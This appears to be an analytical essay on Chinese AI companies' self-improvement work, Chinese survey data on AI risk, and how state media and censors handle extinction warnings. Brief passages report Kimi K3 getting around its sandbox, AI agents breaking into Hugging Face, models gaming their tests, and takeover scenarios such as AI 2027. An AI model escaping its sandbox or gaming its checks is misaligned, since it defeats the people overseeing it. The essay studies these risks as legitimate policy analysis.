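In September 2026, Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie (唐杰) wrote that his company was still far from recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop already exists" (最小的循环已经存在), according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). In two weeks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash had improved the system that runs it, so that the system handled roughly three times as much work.

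The model became cheaper to run but no more intelligent. The starting point was also low, because Zhipu was deploying this kind of service for the first time on a cluster of over 100,000 Chinese-made chips, essential software was missing, and the documentation often left engineers guessing. Still, cheaper computing lets researchers run more experiments, which may help them build a better model.

Tang said that people still set the goals, build the environment that gives the model feedback, and review every high-risk change. This arrangement is sensible as long as such changes are few and people can recognise them.

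Zhipu plans to give its models more of the work. The company had raised 33.5 billion yuan a week earlier and earmarked 60 per cent for recursive self-improvement. Each new GLM model would train in environments that the previous one built. The older model would generate training data, invent tasks and write the programs that check the answers, while people spot-checked the data. If the older model had learned an unintended goal, it would still be creating its successor's training tasks and the programs that grade them.

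jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which sounds much bolder than Tang's "still far". Investors had just funded this more ambitious plan. Zhang Peng had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence eleven months earlier, and his company was now spending about 20 billion yuan on the process most likely to lead to it. A loop that improves itself has no natural stopping point between AGI and superintelligence, though Zhang might answer that Zhipu is aiming at AGI and will stop before superintelligence.

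By November, Tang was calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warning that it creates new risks for human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026). Of these company leaders' remarks on their own technology, this comes closest to a warning about losing control.

Other companies do similar work without using the term. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code but, as Qian points out, did not mention recursive self-improvement. A company may do this work only to make programming cheaper, so counting how often executives mention superintelligence would underestimate how much of the work is under way.

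Researchers from Chinese universities and technology giants have since published a report, "The Last AI Built by Humans", that sets out five stages of AI self-improvement, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). At the lowest level, people lead development, and at the highest, the AI improves the way it improves itself. "The Last AI Built by Humans" cautions that this could require enormous computing power and human supervision. Developers would also need a reliable way to tell real progress from a system exploiting weaknesses in its tests, as would anyone worried about losing control.

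### Promises and tests

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the safety pledge that Scott Singer found surprisingly close to international promises. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams and have testers attack their models to find flaws. Zhipu had already signed the commitments from the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which call for developers to publish the level of severe risk they would consider intolerable.

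The Seoul commitments are the more demanding of the two on loss of control. Taken literally, they would require a company to name a degree of self-improvement at which it would stop. Tang's rule that people review high-risk changes is useful, but it does not set such a threshold.

A company can keep a promise to set up a safety team without working on loss of control, because the team can spend its time testing for forbidden content, which companies have to do anyway. Leading Chinese companies have published less safety research than their American rivals, though they may do unpublished work. When DeepSeek called for AI "whistle-blowers" in November 2025, it was concerned about job losses, as Fortune's *Is China about to win the AI race* (2025) noted.

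### Models that nobody can recall

Most leading Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Supporters of open weights argue that this makes AI safer because outside researchers can test a model without the developer's permission, look inside it and repair the flaws they find. They add that people defending against cyberattacks can use the models too. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to CFR's *The real AI race isn't about models, it's about compute*.

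Liu supports open models because he wants everyone to have the most advanced AI cheaply and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He says he stays at DeepSeek because open models might pull the world back a little from rule by a few companies.

The reply is that nobody can recall an open model once it is released. If researchers find a dangerous flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies remain, and their owners can remove the safety training. Open release also puts copies of the model beyond the developer's reach, whereas a closed model would have to escape before it could copy itself there.

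Moonshot's Kimi K3 illustrates both arguments. In a British test, the model got around its sandbox. Supporters of openness hope for this kind of discovery, but it came only after the release.

Inspection also helps less with AI than with ordinary open-source software. A programmer can find harmful lines by reading the software's code, but nobody can yet identify a model's goals by reading its weights. Outsiders can run more tests than one company would, though a deceptive model might pass those too.

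Open release probably adds little danger while somebody else already offers a more capable model. That defence would fail for any company that took the lead, or if developers elsewhere withheld their most capable models as too dangerous to sell. A compromise would be to let outsiders test a model before releasing its weights, which would keep most of the benefit of inspection. This would delay releases somewhat, and Chinese companies compete partly on how quickly they release.

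### Why so few of them warn

Western laboratories talk about catastrophe far more than Chinese ones. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", in a post reproduced in RedState's *Trump* (2026). He put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. None of the Chinese executives' statements above is as stark. Anthropic continued to build AI, although its chief executive and OpenAI's had agreed that some slowdown was warranted, according to TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'*.

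Liu justifies his work with an argument that Western laboratories often use. He writes that other companies' models would still develop if he slowed down, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". The two industries' conduct therefore differs less than the warnings suggest. Outsiders can still hold a company to its warnings, and Hubinger's admission would be awkward for Anthropic after an accident.

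Political caution explains part of the Chinese silence. The anonymous engineer says that DeepSeek needs approval from the propaganda department of Hangzhou's Party committee for its public statements. This is unconfirmed, but such a requirement would discourage executives from predicting the end of humanity. Liu cut short a passage about a communist future because he worried that censors would block it, but his post stayed online and the state-owned outlet Yicai covered it sympathetically. The five-year plan of March 2026 calls for exploring paths to AGI, and Xi himself has mentioned loss of control, so by late 2026 executives could use official language to raise the subject.

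Chinese companies are behind the frontier, but a gap of about six months is too small to explain the large difference between what they and Western companies say about risk. The heads of the leading Western laboratories signed the 2023 statement on extinction when their models were much weaker than the ones Chinese companies have now. The best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, and Qian also finds in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind. The United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI. Chinese leaders may talk more about risk as they catch up, since Zhipu's statements came soon after Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, described Chinese developers in June as trying to close the gap in self-improving AI.

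Some Chinese executives may say nothing about losing control because they don't take the risk seriously, rather than to conceal concern. Irene Zhang traces the earnestness of the American discussion to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out rationally how to do the most good. China's industry has no such movement. The anonymous engineer says that Chinese intellectual life doesn't cultivate the "technological faith" that belief in AGI requires. Many online readers of Liu's post were contemptuous of American warnings, and some dismissed Dario Amodei's talk of major risks as alarmism.

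Wu says he expects superintelligence. His company sells the computing power that would run it, so he has a commercial reason to say that AI is heading there. Zhipu's leaders needed to persuade investors when they promised a model that trains itself. American executives have investors too, and some critics think their warnings are a form of advertising. But China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so losing customers frightened by such warnings would hurt them more.

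## What surveys show about the Chinese public

Chinese consumers do not seem frightened of AI so far. In an Ipsos poll of 30 countries in the spring of 2025, more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with fewer than 45 per cent of Americans. Asterisk reported these figures from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026.

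Most polling of the Chinese public is about AI's benefits, and the few surveys that come closer to the subject of control are small, unrepresentative or both. Positive answers about benefits don't show that the public is unworried about losing control of AI, because someone who dreads superintelligence can still like the AI products of 2025.

### Whether AI does more good than harm

Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults between 21 March and 4 April 2025, an average of about 770 per country. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), the index chapter that presents the results, notes that Ipsos supplied the Chinese data for 2025 but may not have published them in its own reports, which would make them harder for outsiders to check.

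Chinese respondents were already optimistic about AI before ChatGPT was released, so pride in DeepSeek can't fully explain the more recent results. In a survey that Ipsos published in January 2022, 78 per cent of Chinese respondents said that AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans, and China was the most optimistic country surveyed. Stanford HAI reports that the Chinese figure has since risen nine points, which would put it at about 87 per cent.

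A larger study, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, covered 48,340 people in 47 countries. (Asterisk credits the University of Queensland instead.) Asterisk reports that 73 per cent of Chinese respondents were willing to trust AI at work and 88 per cent deliberately used it there. For Americans, it gives 52 per cent for trust and 48 per cent for use. Those two figures may be swapped, because Stanford HAI describes trust as generally lower than use in North America and Europe, but the gap between Chinese and American respondents is wide either way. Trusting AI with a work task, such as checking an invoice, is also very different from trusting it to remain under human control.

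The KPMG survey was online, and Stanford HAI warns that online surveys in emerging economies can include too many young, urban and educated people. The differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education. This reduces the concern, but no adjustment can recover the views of people who never take online surveys. The Ipsos sample in China probably has the same bias.

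The true Chinese figure may be well below 85 per cent, but sampling is unlikely to have created the gap with the United States. Suppose that 87 per cent of the kind of people who answer online surveys see more benefit than harm in AI, and that nobody else in China does. The national figure would still reach the American 45 per cent if such people made up at least 52 per cent of Chinese adults. More realistically, if they make up half of all adults and 60 per cent of everyone else agrees, the national figure is about 74 per cent.

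Wording can change the answers just as much. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. About three months later Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put the figure at 48 per cent. That 39-point difference, within one country and a few months, is about as large as the gap between China and America. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine hostile machines. The pollsters also offered different sets of answers, and 46 per cent of Monmouth's respondents chose equal amounts of good and harm. Ipsos asked the same question in China and America, so wording can't explain its result unless something changed in translation. But comparing a Chinese figure from one poll with an American figure from another could produce almost any gap, depending on which polls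 were chosen.

### Enthusiastic and worried at once

Even a perfect sample would not show what people mean when they agree that AI is beneficial. Asterisk compares it to calling English beneficial, which many people in China would do because they think English is the language of the future, even if they have little practical use for it. People may similarly agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks because they think it is inevitable and that they must not miss out on it. Judging whether that is the main reason for Chinese optimism requires looking at China's recent history and politics, but either way, the same poll answer can come from someone who is delighted or someone who is scared.

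Ipsos also found that 52 per cent of people worldwide said AI products make them nervous. In China the figure was below half, and China was among the most excited countries. Some Chinese respondents may have been both nervous and optimistic. Since 87 per cent thought AI products more beneficial than harmful, at least 27 per cent must have held both views if, for example, 40 per cent were nervous. Worldwide, optimism and nervousness rose together between 2024 and 2025. The share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by four points, and the share who were nervous rose by two.

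Worry about jobs is the clearest example of a Chinese concern that the benefit question does not capture. Asterisk cites figures showing that 95 per cent of people are willing to accept AI, but 49 per cent believe it will replace jobs. The Economist, citing a state think tank, reported that the share of people worried about jobs rose from 49 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure is close to the 64 per cent of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, and Ipsos found that people in China were relatively hopeful about AI's effect on the job market. Still, the Chinese and American publics look much more alike on jobs than on benefits.

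Survey answers expressing fear of unemployment show that large numbers of Chinese people are willing to share negative views of AI with pollsters, though this fear is distinct from concern about losing control of AI.

The Chinese public's behaviour suggests that people are not very cautious about handing control to AI, at least on a small scale. In 2026, thousands of people, including retirees and housewives, lined up outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones, even though the government had issued several warnings about its security. Some people in the queues may have been more afraid of being left behind than keen on the agent, but anyone seriously worried about AI acting against its owner's wishes would probably not have joined them.

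### What elite students think of smarter machines

The best evidence on the more distant danger is the Jamestown Foundation's survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University. Nick Corvino and Boshen Li conducted it from 18 to 20 April 2024. They recruited the students through Treehole (树洞), an online platform that each university restricts to its current students, and paid each one between 3 and 20 yuan. They used WeChat accounts, stated universities and IP addresses to exclude bots, outsiders and people who answered twice. The respondents were forum users who chose to answer questions about AI, so they aren't a random sample of students at the two universities, let alone of the Chinese public, but they are unusually well informed.

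Eighty per cent agreed that AI will do more good than harm, and 7.5 per cent disagreed. Half agreed that AI will one day be more intelligent than humans, and a third disagreed. Tsinghua students, who reported knowing more about AI, were less likely to agree with this than Peking University students.

Corvino and Li also asked how worried the students were that AI could eventually threaten the human race. They report that 17 per cent agreed that it could and 64 per cent disagreed. The meaning of agreement is a little unclear, because someone may think a threat is possible without worrying about it. If 50 per cent expect AI to surpass humans and only 17 per cent agree that it could threaten the human race, then at least 65 per cent of those who expect smarter machines, or about a third of the whole sample, did not agree that there is such a threat. These students accept the part of the argument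 that many people find hardest to believe but not the conclusion, though some may only have been neutral or unsure about it. They may think that people will keep control of smarter machines, or that the machines would be harmless even without human control. Corvino and Li did not ask a question that could distinguish these views.

The students ranked misaligned AI as the least likely cause of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked the risks of AI by how concerning they were, existential risk received the second-largest number of first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. When Corvino and Li counted all the rankings, it came third, behind surveillance and misinformation. These results are compatible, because a student may consider AI the least likely thing to wipe out humanity and still consider extinction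 one of the worst things AI could do. Whether the students rank extinction by AI near the bottom or near the top therefore depends on the question.

### Comparing the students with Americans

Corvino and Li took several of their questions from a poll that Rethink Priorities conducted in April 2023. The poll covered 2,444 American adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and Rethink Priorities weighted the answers to represent the country. Respondents chose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Forty-two per cent chose nuclear war, 8 per cent a pandemic and 4 per cent AI, which came last, below an asteroid impact.

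AI came last in both countries. The comparison is inexact because the students ranked all the causes while the Americans picked one, and the students' list had natural disasters in place of asteroids. But considering AI the least likely cause of extinction doesn't set the Chinese students apart from Americans, whom people usually describe as frightened of AI. A ranking also doesn't show how likely people think each danger is. Someone who gives nuclear war a 25 per cent chance of ending humanity would rank AI below it whether they gave AI a 20 per cent chance or a one-in-a-million chance.

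Other questions separate the two groups better. The American figures in this table are from Rethink Priorities except where it names another pollster.

| Subject | Chinese students, April 2024 | American adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% agree | 48% (Monmouth: 9%) |
| Worry about AI in daily life | 31% concerned | 28% worry at least a fair amount |
| AI will become more intelligent than people | 50% agree | 67% think it at least moderately likely |
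| A pause in developing large AI systems | 35% for, 43% against | 51% for, 25% against |
| AI as a threat to the human race | 17% agree | 22% think extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years (YouGov: 46% concerned) |
| AI among causes of extinction | Last | Last |

The students, however, worried slightly more than Americans about AI in daily life. Among Americans, 72 per cent worried little or not at all, while 49 per cent of the students gave equivalent answers. Some of that difference may arise because the students were offered a neutral option, which 20 per cent chose.

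The row about a threat to humanity is the most relevant to loss of control and the hardest to interpret, because American results vary with the question. Corvino and Li closely followed YouGov's wording. Their figure for the Chinese students was 17 per cent, while YouGov found that 46 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction within a fixed period, only 9 per cent considered this at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22 per cent within 50. The students' figure is within the range of these American results. They were probably still less worried than Americans, because the wording closest to theirs produced the highest American figure, but the gap of nearly 30 points may overstate the difference.

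Age and sex account for some of the other gaps. In the American poll, men opposed a pause about one and a half times as often as women did, and the oldest people were the most supportive of one. The Chinese sample was young and 60 per cent male, so it was probably less supportive of a pause than a sample of all Chinese adults would have been. Age and sex don't explain the gap on extinction in the same way. Older Americans were less likely than younger ones to think AI was at all likely to cause extinction, so the Chinese students' youth should have made them more worried. A better comparison would be with students at universities such as Stanford and MIT, who might also like AI more than their parents do.

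Answers to the pause question are also hard to interpret. A student could oppose a pause because he thinks AI is safe, or because he thinks it is dangerous and wants China to have it before America does.

Both surveys are also old. Corvino and Li asked their questions before the Third Plenum called for AI safety oversight, Xi spoke in Shanghai about losing control of AI, and a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The students surveyed in 2024 may have changed their minds since.

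### Other surveys that come near the subject

Zeng Yi's research organisation, the Center for Long-term AI, surveyed Chinese respondents about the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter, which Zeng had signed. According to the Jamestown Foundation, 27 per cent supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and just under 6 per cent supported pausing all research into large models. But 91 per cent wanted a compulsory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services.

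The students, too, strongly supported government regulation of AI but were much less supportive of stopping it. This is close to the official view of AI as a powerful tool that the state can manage, and it is also what one would expect from people who like a technology and rarely think about superintelligence. In another survey by the centre, of students and scholars in AI-related fields, 76 per cent thought strong AI (AI at or above the human level) could be achieved. But Jamestown reports that around 90 per cent expected it only after 2120, which gives them little reason to want a pause now.

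One small study does cover control directly. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) gave 60 people from China and 52 from Germany short statements about what AI might do within ten years. Participants rated how likely each outcome was, how risky it would be for them, how useful it would be, and how good or bad it would be overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from minus 100 to plus 100, with zero as neutral.

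One statement was that AI "can no longer be controlled by humans". The Chinese participants rated this fairly unlikely, with an average of minus 37, while the German average was exactly neutral. The difference in perceived risk was much larger, with an average of 7 in the Chinese sample and 70 in the German one. At face value, the idea of losing control of AI greatly alarmed the Germans and barely bothered the Chinese.

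But each participant rated a random 15 of the 71 statements, so on average only about a dozen people from each country rated any one of them. With so few people, one or two unusual answers can change which country appears more worried, and some of the other results are strange enough to call for caution. The German participants gave the statement that AI "destroys humanity" a risk score of minus 21, which is on the safe side of neutral, while the Chinese participants gave it 14. Every Chinese participant who rated misuse of AI by criminals gave it the maximum risk. The Chinese also saw more risk than the Germans in AI becoming more intelligent than humans (40 against 15), which points in the opposite direction from the result about control.

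Brauner and colleagues advise caution about single statements and rely on the averages across all 71. On average, the Chinese participants saw less risk than the Germans (4 against 18) and much more overall value (20 against minus 12), and both differences were statistically significant. Even these averages may not apply far beyond the participants, who were mostly well-educated acquaintances of the researchers, or acquaintances of those acquaintances. The same paper cites an earlier comparison by Sindermann and colleagues (2022), who found that Chinese participants accepted AI more readily than Germans did but found no such difference in how much they feared it. If that is right, we can't reliably infer how much the two groups differ in fear from how much they differ in enthusiasm.

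### How worried Western publics are now

Western concern about AI is easier to document, but much of the evidence has the same fault as the Chinese polls. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which draws on a 2026 survey of 32 countries, reports that 35 per cent of Americans described AI's present effect on society as negative, 10 per cent as positive, and most as mixed. Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse, and majorities were pessimistic about its effect on disinformation and jobs. Canadians, Australians and the British were also more nervous and less excited about AI than people elsewhere.

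None of this is about losing control of AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, based on a 2025 survey in 25 countries, likewise finds more concern than excitement about AI's growing use, but it doesn't separate concern about losing control from other concerns.

People in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in America and Britain, according to *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on North American and European opinion. The review found mixed evidence on whether North Americans and Europeans feel more positive or negative about AI, though their expectations may lean towards concern. Many people express both feelings, and results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing.

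The high American figures for concern about extinction date from the first half of 2023, when the subject was new and in the headlines. They include YouGov's 46 per cent and the 61 per cent who thought AI threatened humanity's future in a poll cited by the Center for AI Safety. Even then, fewer than 10 per cent of Americans told Rethink Priorities that they worried about AI a lot in their daily lives. People who have never considered the end of humanity may say it concerns them because a pollster has just mentioned it, and few people want to describe themselves as relaxed about it.

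Only 31 per cent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, according to Stanford HAI. That was the lowest share of any country in the survey, where the average was 54 per cent. Forty-one per cent of Americans expect that federal regulation will not go far enough, and 27 per cent expect it to go too far. Both the American public and the Chinese students want rules for AI, but the Americans are much less confident that the rules will be good.

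### Whether Chinese respondents hide their fears

All these comparisons assume that people in China tell pollsters what they think. The students had some reason not to, because they had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid. Their answers were supposed to be anonymous, but a nervous student might have wondered who else would see them. Corvino and Li consider two of their questions political, one about regulation and one about cooperation with the United States, and the answers to both matched what the government prefers. For example, 61 per cent rejected the statement that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between the two countries, and 26 per cent accepted it.

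Other answers make heavy self-censorship less likely. The students most often chose surveillance or loss of privacy as the most concerning risk of AI, with 27 per cent of first-place votes. A student trying to please the authorities would surely have picked something else. The students' answers about cooperation and the threat to humanity also show that they did not simply agree with whatever they read.

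The Ipsos figures allow a rough estimate of how many Chinese respondents would have to be hiding doubts about AI to explain the gap with Americans. About 15 per cent of Chinese respondents and 55 per cent of Americans declined to call AI more beneficial than harmful. If the Americans answered honestly and the true Chinese figure is also 55 per cent, then 40 per cent of Chinese respondents called AI more beneficial than harmful without believing it. They would make up about 73 per cent (40/55) of all the unconvinced Chinese respondents.

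Less hiding would explain only part of the gap. The true figure would be 30 per cent if half of the unconvinced hid their view and 20 per cent if a quarter did, both far below the American figure.

Political scientists can measure this kind of hiding with a list experiment, a method they have used to estimate concealed opposition to governments, including China's. They randomly divide respondents into two groups. People in the first group see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. People in the second group do the same with those four statements plus a sensitive one. If the average is 2.0 in the first group and 2.3 in the second, about 30 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has revealed their own answer to it. The researchers can then compare that figure with the share who agree when asked directly.

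Three-quarters of the people who hold a risky opinion about the Party could conceivably conceal it. If 95 per cent of people said they supported the Party when asked directly, and a list experiment put real support at 80 per cent, then 15 of every 20 non-supporters, or 75 per cent, would be hiding their view. So the 73 per cent concealment rate that would erase the gap over AI is not absurd in itself. But people would have to be about as afraid to doubt AI products as to oppose the Party, which is hard to believe when so many of them tell pollsters that AI will take jobs.

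Seventeen per cent of the students saw AI as a threat to the human race. If the true figure were 46 per cent, as in YouGov's survey, 63 per cent of the worried students would have had to hide their fear. They had no obvious reason to do so, since the party line in April 2024 already included keeping AI under human control and several of their own professors had publicly warned about extinction.

A cheaper check is to ask people what they think others believe, since people who are embarrassed by their own opinion may still answer honestly about other people's. When Rethink Priorities tried this in the United States, 9 per cent of Americans considered extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely, but respondents guessed on average that 18 per cent of the population did. Some respondents may have been hiding their fear, or people may be bad at guessing what others think.

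A fairly small list experiment could test whether a large share of Chinese respondents hide doubts about AI. With 500 people in each group, and counts that typically vary by about one statement from person to person, the estimate would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect 40 points of hidden doubt easily, though not doubt hidden by only a few people.

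## How state media and censorship shape the discussion

Chinese outlets often report American warnings of human extinction within a day, though they are much less reliable about reporting the parts that concern China. So even though China censors its press, lack of exposure to the argument for worrying is a poor explanation for the calm in Chinese surveys, at least among people who follow technology news.

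### How *AI 2027* reached Chinese readers

People in China could open the English website of *AI 2027* without special software, even though its story has Chinese AI systems betraying the Communist Party. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four coauthors published this forecast in the form of a story in early April 2025. In it, an American company automates its own research and builds superintelligence within three years. A Chinese company called DeepCent follows using stolen American model weights, so neither country dares to slow down. In one ending, AI kills humanity with a bioweapon. In the other, a small American committee gets its AI under control just in time and makes a deal with China's weaker superintelligence.

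Many Chinese readers learned of the forecast through AI Era (新智元), a WeChat account with millions of followers. Within a day it published an article headlined "Doomsday timeline is here!", which said superintelligence would take over the world in 2027 and turn humans into NPCs, the background characters in a video game. Sina Finance and the state-run news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) carried it. In AI Era's timeline, AI learns to improve itself in June 2027, and by December humans have only a few months left to control their future. The article also reported Kokotajlo's earlier estimate of a 70 per cent chance that AI would destroy humanity, and ended with critics who found the forecast unscientific.

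AI Era's timeline omits DeepCent, the theft and the race. It keeps the machine takeover but drops much of the reason for it, because in the original the developers ignore warning signs for fear that the other country will get ahead. Someone who read only this timeline would have little reason to think that an agreement between Washington and Beijing might help.

One editor's cut can also spread when other outlets copy the article. AI Era said the forecast was 76 pages long, when it has 71. Two days later a small Chinese site repeated the wrong page count and, like AI Era, left out China, so it had probably copied from AI Era or from someone who had. The same omission in several outlets doesn't mean that several editors made the same decision, or that anyone ordered them to.

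Some smaller posts kept more. One on Juejin, a website for programmers, covered the race, the stolen models and even Taiwan under the title "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article". Calling it fiction may have made those subjects safer to mention, or perhaps no censor saw the post, which had only 24 views after two weeks. On the video site Bilibili, a user posted the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the forecasters, which ended before the sections on the race with China and on misaligned AI. Since the user simply kept the beginning, the omission is weak evidence that the rest was forbidden.

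The liveliest discussion was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where one thread had over 155,000 views within weeks. Users argued about what AI Era had cut, including the race and American restrictions on chip sales, and about how hard it would be to align such a system. Many objected to China being cast as the villain. Some called the forecast semi-science fiction written to influence American policy, while one took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had held up. Nobody outside Zhihu can tell how many comments were removed. Complaints about American bias are among the safest things to post in China, so they may be overrepresented in the thread.

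### What editors cut, and on whose orders

In the fullest study of this kind of coverage, written for AI Frontiers, Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, examined 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years: *AI 2027*, Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks and two coauthors. Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four, but only 43 per cent of the Chinese sources mentioned it.

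The figure was 60 per cent for *AI 2027* and 18 per cent for Amodei's essay. Part of the difference may be that the race drives the plot of *AI 2027*, so it is hard to retell the story without it. But two translations also removed Amodei's description of the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The financial news provider Wall Street News (华尔街见闻) left out the paragraph containing it from an otherwise nearly complete translation, and a headhunting firm replaced the Party with "large state entities". Both kept his general warning that a government might use AI to seize power, but left readers to work out which government he had in mind.

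Duff thinks that individual writers and editors made most of these cuts. The originals are freely available in China, and some Chinese sources discuss the rivalry openly, which would be odd if there were a general order against it. He adds that readers may find new technology more interesting than geopolitics. All this is plausible, but even without an order, a writer may cut a paragraph because he knows he could lose his account.

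Duff found that 85 per cent of the sources took no position on the essays, and he describes the coverage as generally serious and sympathetic. But a neutral summary is also the least risky kind to publish, so the figure is better evidence that people can discuss the subject than that they agree with the essays.

### The extinction warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, replied publicly that AI could kill all humans, and Samuel Marks, who leads another, agreed with them. The American news site Axios reported the exchange in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). About three hours later, the Chinese portal ifeng carried a Global Times version. Guangming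 Online, the website of a Party newspaper, republished it the next morning (Cowhig, 2026, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*).

Comparing the two texts shows what the Chinese editors did with the warning.

| In the Axios article | In the Global Times version |
|---|---|
| AI could destroy humans "this decade" | Kept in the first sentence, but the headline has "in the future" (将来) |
| Coxon: it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Kept, with "in the future" in place of the date |
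| Hubinger: a chance above 10 per cent within a decade, and no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Kept |
| Marks: extinction could come in the next few years, and senior staff worry most | Kept |
| Critics: the companies are hyping their products | Kept |
| Nobody is calling AI an imminent high-level threat (last paragraph) | Printed twice, the first time in the opening paragraph |
| It seems reckless not to take the insiders seriously | Dropped |
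| "America, China and others" need to change how they review and release models | Dropped |

Global Times's summary was fair, apart from the extra reassurance. The vaguer date was probably not policy. Two days later the paper ran a longer report saying that AI developers believe the technology *will* cause human extinction before 2030, which is a stronger claim than Coxon's. Translators also get the date wrong by accident. 3DM's *AI研究员：本十年末 AI可能会毁灭我们所有人* (2026), an item on a mainland gaming site, gives the right date in its headline but puts the danger at the end of the century in its text. Taiwan's UDN, which is not subject to mainland censorship, seems to have made the same mistake.

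The missing reference to China is also weaker evidence of censorship than it seems, because the reference came in an aside to American readers, especially members of Congress, that a Chinese editor might well have cut anyway.

Global Times added Coxon's charge that OpenAI and Anthropic were behaving irresponsibly and gambling with people's lives, which was not in VandeHei and Allen's text. It did not quote his explanation, included in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), that Anthropic carries on because its leaders think "no one else will act responsibly". It also left out Marks's remark that developers believe they are racing against less responsible rivals. Some of those rivals might be Chinese.

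Global Times said in its longer report of 11 September that Coxon resigned because he was angry about the unrestrained competition between American technology companies. The reporter, Liu Haoran, described a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and others to ban the development of superintelligence, a Republican senator's support for guardrails, and the White House's hostility to regulation. The report mentions no Chinese company, and a reader could conclude from it that AI might kill everyone and that only people in America are responsible for the danger.

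That probably explains much of why editors felt able to print it, as it does for Zeng Yi's interview in *People's Daily*.

Xi's own words also gave editors some protection. *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?*, a New York Times article by Vivian Wang from 4 March 2026, quotes Xi telling Party leaders that China must not let AI "spiral out of control". If the Chinese word was 失控, he used it about AI months before the Shanghai speech in which Rebecca Arcesati thought it was new.

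### What censors do remove

Censors seem to be stricter about AI that already affects people's lives. The New York Times reports that crashes involving self-driving cars have attracted wide attention online, but censors have taken down the posts. It suggests that officials may be silencing pessimists because they are promoting AI as a source of economic growth.

News of a crash can still get past the censors. In March 2025 three people died when a Xiaomi car hit a concrete divider at 97 kilometres an hour, shortly after its driver-assistance system had alerted the driver to take control. Caixin Global (2025) covered the crash and reported that the government responded by telling carmakers to stop calling such systems "autonomous driving". Censors may be more willing to allow a story that ends with the government fixing the problem, though one case isn't enough to show that.

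In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) writes that the state has also censored articles that urged it to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the world, or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. She describes the case of Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua who criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway in 2019 and later warned that a proposed national cyber identification system would expand state control. The authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended her account.

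None of these cases concerns superintelligence. Lao and the "AI island" articles criticised choices the Chinese government had made, whereas a prediction that an AI built in California will exterminate humanity does not criticise the government.

Complaints about jobs are somewhere in between. State media outlets have compared taxi drivers who worry about driverless cars to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The comparison makes the drivers look like enemies of progress, although they fear losing their income, as the Luddites rightly did. But The Next Web's *China’s state-run Workers’ Daily calls for a ‘dam’ to protect labour rights* reports that an official newspaper has asked for more protection for workers as AI spreads.

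State media outlets praised a Chinese court's ruling that a company could not fire a man on the grounds that AI had taken over his job. ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* found Zhihu users who doubted that the ruling would protect anyone, and their comments were still online. Yaqiu Wang agrees that people can discuss job losses and scams, especially when they frame these as matters of responsible governance.

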